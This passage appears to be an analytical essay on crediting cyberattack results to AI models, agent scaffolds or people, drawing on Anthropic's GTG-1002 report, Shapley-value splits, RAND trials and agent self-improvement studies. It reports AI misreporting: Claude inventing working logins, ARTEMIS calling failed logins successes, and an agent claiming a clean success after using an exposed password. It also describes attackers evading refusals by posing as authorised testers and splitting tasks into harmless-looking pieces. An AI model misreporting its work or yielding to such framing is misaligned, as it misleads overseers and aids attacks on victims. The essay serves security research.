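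The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. It split each intrusion into small technical jobs, gave them to Claude sub-agents, recorded the state of the attack and moved the attack from one phase to the next. The model mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic says the attackers focused their development on connecting these parts rather than on new methods of attack. People selected the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the move from exploration to exploitation and the choice of which data to take.

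In between, Claude mapped networks, found and tested weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

The framework also kept the model from refusing, an effect that benchmarks rarely measure. The attackers posed as a security firm doing authorised tests, and the small tasks they gave the model looked harmless out of context. ARTEMIS likewise outperformed Claude Code and MAPTA on the university network partly because it did not refuse.

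The estimate of 80% to 90% measures the model's share of the labour, and is little evidence of how much the scaffold helped. A model could perform nine-tenths of the steps and still fail without the framework that chose and connected them. Measuring the scaffold's contribution would require giving plain Claude Code the same targets and the same human decisions. Nobody outside Anthropic can even approximate this test, because the company released neither the framework nor the victims' names, and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic could observe what passed through its own service, but it could see much less of what the attackers did elsewhere, including how much time they spent building the framework and correcting the model's mistakes.

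## What the trend implies for crediting people or models

When Anthropic estimated that its model did most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, it assigned credit by counting who performed each step. Credit can also be measured by how much worse the attack would have gone without the scaffold, or with an older model. This second measure is more useful for deciding what to build or what to worry about, but the answer depends on what replaces the scaffold or model.

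### Two ways to divide the same rise

Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same tasks, first in a generic agent and then in a specialised scaffold.

| | Generic agent | Specialised scaffold | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| New model | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Gain from the new model | 65 points | 20 points | |

Going from the old model in a generic agent to the new model in the scaffold raises the success rate by 75 points. Adding the scaffold first credits it with 55 of those points and the new model with 20, while changing the model first credits the model with 65 and the scaffold with 10. The four figures give no reason to choose one order over the other, but a company that sells scaffolds will prefer the first and a company that sells models the second.

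The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together, averages each one's contribution over both orders. The scaffold gets (55 + 10) / 2 = 32.5 points and the model gets (65 + 20) / 2 = 42.5, for a total of 75. Separately, the scaffold adds 55 points and the new model adds 65, or 120 in total, but together they add only 75. Subtracting half of the 45-point overlap from each gives the same shares.

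This is a reasonable way to split a prize between two teams. But no user would observe a 32.5-point gain, since the scaffold adds either 55 points or 10. The split also can't show who deserves credit for a particular attack, because the new model might have succeeded without the scaffold.

The result also depends on the starting point. If the comparison starts with no model instead of the old model, and we assume that the scaffold alone solves nothing, the new model gets 75 of the 80 points and the scaffold gets 5. The scaffold's share of the credit falls from 43% to 6%, although the final system and its score are the same.

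Crediting each part of a system with a single number can also obscure how the parts work together. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the gains from training a search agent among the agent's four roles. With one small model, training the reasoning role alone added 0.1 points, yet its Shapley value was 10.3, nearly all of it from combinations with other roles. With another model, the same role added 18.8 points alone and had a Shapley value of 20.6. A builder who could train only one role would need to know the gain from training each role alone.

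Other rules divide the credit differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores between the model, the harness, their interaction and chance, and includes the whole interaction in its "harness share". Applied to the invented figures, with chance left out, that rule gives the scaffold 46% of the variation. Crediting the interaction to the model instead would lower the scaffold's share to 31%.

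The credit each scaffold component deserves can also change with the model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that the interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A component's value measured with one model may therefore be wrong for the next. Testing every combination again takes much more work for larger scaffolds, because each added component doubles the number of combinations, and a scaffold with ten components would have 1,024.

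### The combinations that studies leave out

All these rules need results for every combination of model and scaffold, which few studies have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers often report gains over a base model but rarely measure directly how much of the gain comes from the scaffold. It tests every combination by varying the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks.

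For web hacking, scores are available for three of the four combinations of agent and model. With GPT-5, MAPTA scored 76.9% and plain Codex scored 67.3%. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex scored 92.3%, but Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA. The table takes the published figures at face value and shows how the credit would change with the missing score.

| Assumed MAPTA score with GPT-5.5 | Total rise | Scaffold's Shapley value | Scaffold's share |
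|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.7 points | 8.7 points | 26% |
| 92.3%, the same as Codex | 25.0 points | 4.8 points | 19% |
| 87.3%, five points below Codex | 20.0 points | 2.3 points | 12% |

The scaffold's share of the credit can't exceed about a quarter, because no score can exceed 100%. But if MAPTA scored more than 9.6 points below Codex with the newer model, its average contribution would be negative.

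Researchers often don't test the newest model in the old scaffold, as with Sonnet 4.5 and Incalmo. Once a generic agent does well, they have little reason to go back to a scaffold that an earlier model needed. Peng and colleagues left a different gap, testing their generic agents with only one model.

Filling the grid won't help much if the generic agent is already close to a perfect score. Dhakal and colleagues propose that a gain of up to 5 points means a scaffold adds little that a benchmark can detect, and a gain above 15 is a substantial advantage. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 is only 7.7 points short of a perfect score, so even a scaffold that solved every task with that model could not count as substantially better.

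### What drops out when both sides have it

People would still contribute to an agent's results even if a study filled every cell and found that a specialised scaffold added nothing to the newest model. The scaffold gain is the difference in performance between two agents, so it excludes the effect of anything both agents share. People trained the model that both agents use, wrote the security tools on both machines, and chose and prepared the tasks.

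Some of the human work may have moved into training, as Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5's security skills suggests. Developers have also begun selling versions of their models tuned for security. Even without such tuning, models learn from what security researchers have published about weaknesses and how they found them. To measure how much this matters, a developer would have to train the same model with and without security material.

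The comparison also doesn't show how much public tools contribute. Dhakal and colleagues' plain agents all ran on Kali Linux, whose tools security specialists have developed over many years. A plain agent that calls a mature scanning program is using a good deal of expert work, even if none of its scaffold was written for security.

The people who set up a task can do much of the work before the agent starts. On CyberGym, the success rate falls to 3.5% without the usual description of the flaw. The person who wrote that description had already found the flaw, which is often the hard part. Koyalwar cites the 3.5% figure in *Watching Agents Work* as a warning about how much a benchmark's design affects its scores.

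Choosing where to look matters as much on live systems. SC Media describes a comparison in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a weakness. A human analyst searched more broadly, found an exposed management page that still had its default password, and gained full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents do well at low cost when they have enough direction and a clear target. A person who supplies both deserves part of the credit for the agent's success.

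The operator also decides which model to use, how long it may run and how many times to try. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that each doubling of the computing budget added a similar amount of progress, with no plateau. Paying for more tokens requires no security expertise, but it is still a human decision that affects the result, so a score is weak evidence of the model's ability unless the budget is known.

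### An audit of agents left to find their own way

Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, looked at what models do when nobody gives them a method. His agents had to hack 54 web targets from a benchmark called Argus without source code or hints, and the prompt in effect only told them to hack the site. He tested Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

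The open models together solved 52 of the targets and Anthropic's solved 48. The best open model, Kimi K3, solved 45. In most successful runs, the model guessed the exact weakness from a familiar pattern and tested it, rather than following the usual sequence of exploring, listing possible entry points and then attacking. This was usually cheaper and faster than a systematic search.

Koyalwar also read 54 failures by hand. The agent failed to discover the weakness in only one of them. In 46, it attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish the attack. He concludes that more methodology would not have made the other 53 runs succeed.

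That is fair if methodology means a procedure for finding weaknesses, but it goes too far as a conclusion about specialised scaffolds. One agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it left one character unencoded. Another found the right machine name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine. Tools that reject malformed input could plausibly prevent the first mistake, and a memory that tracks machines could plausibly prevent the second. PentestGPT V2 has both. So the audit weakens the case for scaffolds that direct the search, but scaffolds that help a model apply what it already knows may still help.

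Koyalwar's tests support this reading. Changing the harness moved the total by more than the four-target gap between the open and closed models, so he declines to call either group better. Scaffolding still mattered, even though none of it taught the agents how to hack.

He thinks the ability generalised from public internet text in the models' training data. The models' written reasoning fits this, because it often identifies a type of weakness immediately, and the benchmark creates a new flag for every run, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. But he only observed the models' behaviour and did not vary their training data. If he is right, some of the credit belongs to the many people who published what they knew about attacks, and a comparison between a model and a scaffold leaves them out.

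Reading the runs also showed that some successes should not be credited as hacking. Six of the challenges released the flag without any exploitation, one of them after an ordinary purchase. In about half of all successful runs, the agent left the intended path. Koyalwar checked a subset of runs for side channels, such as a password exposed in the test environment, and found that roughly a quarter obtained the flag through one. In one of these runs, the agent's intended attack was already working when it found an exposed password and used that instead, yet its final report described a clean success.

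A single researcher did this audit for a company with a commercial interest in security testing, and he saved the supporting data for a conference talk. Two of his measurements differ by a factor of about five on how many failures come from lack of ability rather than from bad luck or a short budget. His sorting of the failures would be more convincing if a second person had repeated it without seeing his labels.

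### RAND's two tests of the same challenges

In a randomised trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit research institute RAND tested how much AI helps people with little hacking experience (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 participants three attack chains to complete. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

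The AI tools made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. The model also refused a request from half of the people with AI access.

RAND then gave the same challenges to a coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung.

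The second result is strong evidence that these challenges no longer require a specialised scaffold or an expert user. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models, because the scaffold also changed and people were largely uninvolved in the retest. In the trial, people used models as chatbots and carried out the attacks themselves for up to eight hours. In the retest, newer models ran inside an agent that could issue commands and read the results.

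GPT-5, one of the chatbots in the trial, solved about two-thirds of the XBOW web tasks when run in plain Codex. If it could do similarly well on RAND's challenges, much of the improvement would come from the general-purpose scaffold, which people also built, though not with hacking in mind. RAND could check this by running the 2025 models in a coding agent.

No novices took part in the retest, so the claim about them is an inference, though a reasonable one. Someone still had to install the agent, point it at a target and notice when it got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model exploit the progress a different model had made on a target, which saved it time and money. Crediting only one model in that case would be too simple, because both contributed.

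### When a model improves its own scaffold

So far, a scaffold gain has meant a gain from human engineering. That equation fails if the model writes the scaffold.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied what an attacker could do with an openly available model and a little computing power, without outside expertise. The researchers, most of them at Princeton, used the model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in an existing hacking scaffold and tested five ways to improve the agent:

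- running the agent repeatedly on the same task
- letting each run last longer
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- training the model further on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

The budget was eight hours on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36. On 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, the starting agent succeeded 58% of the time in a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt, the best of the five methods, raised that success rate by more than 40% in relative terms.

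Most of this gain came from making many attempts instead of one. Ten attempts with an unchanged prompt left an average of 7.3 of the 36 tasks unsolved, a success rate of about 80% and a relative gain of about 37%. Ten attempts with the prompt rewritten each time left 6.7 unsolved, so rewriting the prompt added a little over half a solved task on average.

Wei and colleagues recognise that an attacker can't always try again, because some targets keep a record of earlier attempts and may, for instance, lock an account after several failed logins. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand. Both methods suited to this made the agent perform better on a single attempt. The training method needed only 33 successful runs, but it used about 7 of the 8 processor-hours in the budget, and longer training made the model's attempts less varied. Redesigning the workflow took about two processor-hours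 per round, which left time for about three rounds, and scores varied widely between designs.

The model produced the new design, but people made the search for it manageable. The researchers wrote the model's instructions, supplied 54 practice tasks with known flags, confined it to one part of the program and gave it a list of mistakes to avoid.

A fairer test of self-improvement gives both agents the same number of attempts. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a minimal agent that diagnoses each failure and revises its own instructions, skills and handling of output. The agent works on several versions of itself at once and keeps the more promising ones. Across four open models and several sets of hacking tasks, its success rate averaged 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the unchanged agent given 16 attempts. Repetition can't explain this, because the unchanged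 agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth attempt and its sixteenth.

The self-revising agent also beat six human-designed scaffolds with every model and on every set of tasks, but it had up to 16 attempts and they had only four. When all had four attempts, even the unchanged agent did better than both specialised rivals in 5 of the 16 pairings of model and task set. The evidence that models can usefully revise a simple scaffold is therefore stronger than the evidence that they design better scaffolds than experts do.

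The method also needs an automatic check for success, such as a flag, and permission to fail many times. Fan and colleagues argue that hacking suits self-improvement because success is usually easy to confirm. That is true of practice targets, but on a live network an agent could learn from false successes, like the failed logins that ARTEMIS reported as working.

### How far a self-made scaffold transfers

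Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, has studied the same process outside security. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve other agents by editing their prompts, tools and control flow. Their system, also called VeRO, saves every version of the edited agent, limits the number of tests, and gives the coding agent a structured record of what went wrong.

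Scale's first account covers 105 optimisation runs on five benchmarks, and the published paper adds 15 more for an outside method. Ursekar and colleagues report an average improvement of roughly 8% to 9% with the best setups on the three benchmarks that involve using tools, and almost no improvement on the two that mainly test reasoning. The agents being improved all ran GPT-4.1 mini, and the reasoning results suggest that a better scaffold could not make up for what that model lacked.

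The improvements did not reliably carry over to other models. The clearest success was a customer-service agent that the coding agent had tuned for GPT-4.1 mini. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.81 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.55 to 0.79 with GPT-4.1. But changes tuned for general-assistant questions raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.08 to 0.16 and lowered Gemini Flash's from 0.26 to 0.21. On science questions, a tuned agent lost 5 points with Sonnet 4.5. The science and assistant tests had about 100 questions or fewer, so several of these changes could be due to chance, but the mixed results are reason enough to retest a scaffold after changing the model.

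Gains also depended on how good the agent was to begin with. A minimal agent improved by up to 11.5 points on the general-assistant questions, and a more sophisticated one by up to 6.9. Similarly, the advantage of human-built scaffolds looks largest against a weak baseline.

Human engineering made automatic engineering work noticeably better. The original agents averaged 0.50 over the five benchmarks. Claude Code raised that to 0.53 without VeRO's tools and 0.55 with them, and Scale's own coding agent with the full system raised it to 0.61. All three setups used Sonnet 4.5 to make the improvements. Ursekar and colleagues didn't have human engineers do the same job, so it's unclear whether 0.61 is good. The coding agents also showed little variety in what they changed, most often editing prompts. None of the benchmarks involved security.

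### Who earns the credit for a self-made scaffold

When a model writes the scaffold, researchers can still measure the scaffold gain against the original agent, but that gain no longer measures what people contributed.

To measure that, researchers would have to vary the human part and hold the rest fixed. VeRO comes close to doing this. Sonnet 4.5 did the improving in every case, and the average gain was 3 points with an ordinary coding agent and 11 with everything Scale had built. The 8-point difference is a rough measure of how much Scale's engineers helped, even though they didn't write the improved agents. Researchers could extend Wei and colleagues' redesign experiment in the same way, by withholding the list of mistakes or the practice tasks.

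A large scaffold gain therefore doesn't prove human skill, since a model may have written the scaffold. A gain of zero also doesn't prove that people did nothing, since they may have put their expertise into training.

The question also matters legally. Wei and colleagues note that under US liability law, courts may have to consider how someone could foreseeably modify a model. They excluded outside expertise from their experiments partly because it would make it unclear whether the model or the outside source had created the risk. If $36 of computing is a foreseeable modification, a developer that tests its model only in a single attempt with a fixed scaffold may be understating what the model can do.

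### How to read an old result with a scaffold

When an older model succeeds inside a specialised scaffold, the credit belongs to the two together. In the invented example, the old model solves 5% of the tasks in a generic agent and 60% in the scaffold. If the scaffold solves nothing without a model, the Shapley value assigns 27.5 of the 60 points to the scaffold and 32.5 to the old model, but neither could have come near 60% without the other. Crediting the model alone would mislead someone who plans to use it in a generic agent, and crediting the scaffold alone would mislead someone who plans to run it with a cheaper model.

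A scaffolded result may also preview what later models will do in a generic agent. Sonnet 3.5 needed Incalmo to get data from the Equifax network, but Sonnet 4.5 needed only a shell. On two older benchmarks, a less specialised agent matched a specialised agent's score within about three months. Testing a current model with a scaffold is therefore worthwhile even if the tester expects nobody to use the scaffold, because the test can show which attacks may soon become easy.

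The preview isn't reliable, though, and gives no date. With only a shell, Sonnet 4.5 still obtained nothing on five of the nine networks where Anthropic tested it. Much depends on what the scaffold supplied. A later model may have learned to choose the right exploit or write a plan, but it is less likely to make up for the absence of a tool or of instructions that kept an earlier model from refusing.

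The most serious mistake would be to add a scaffold gain measured with an old model to a new model's score. In the invented example, the new model scores 70% without the scaffold and 80% with it, but adding the old gain of 55 points would predict an impossible 125%. Measuring the gain in other ways avoids impossible figures but still predicts too high a score. The scaffold removed 58% of the old model's failures, and the same reduction would put the new model at 87%. It multiplied the old model's odds of success by 28.5, and the same multiplier would put the new model at over 98%.

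Conversely, a scaffold that adds only 10 points to the new model on these tasks may add far more on harder ones, where the new model in a generic agent might again succeed only 5% of the time. Forecasting a scaffold's gain therefore requires measuring it with the new model, on tasks as hard as those the forecast covers.
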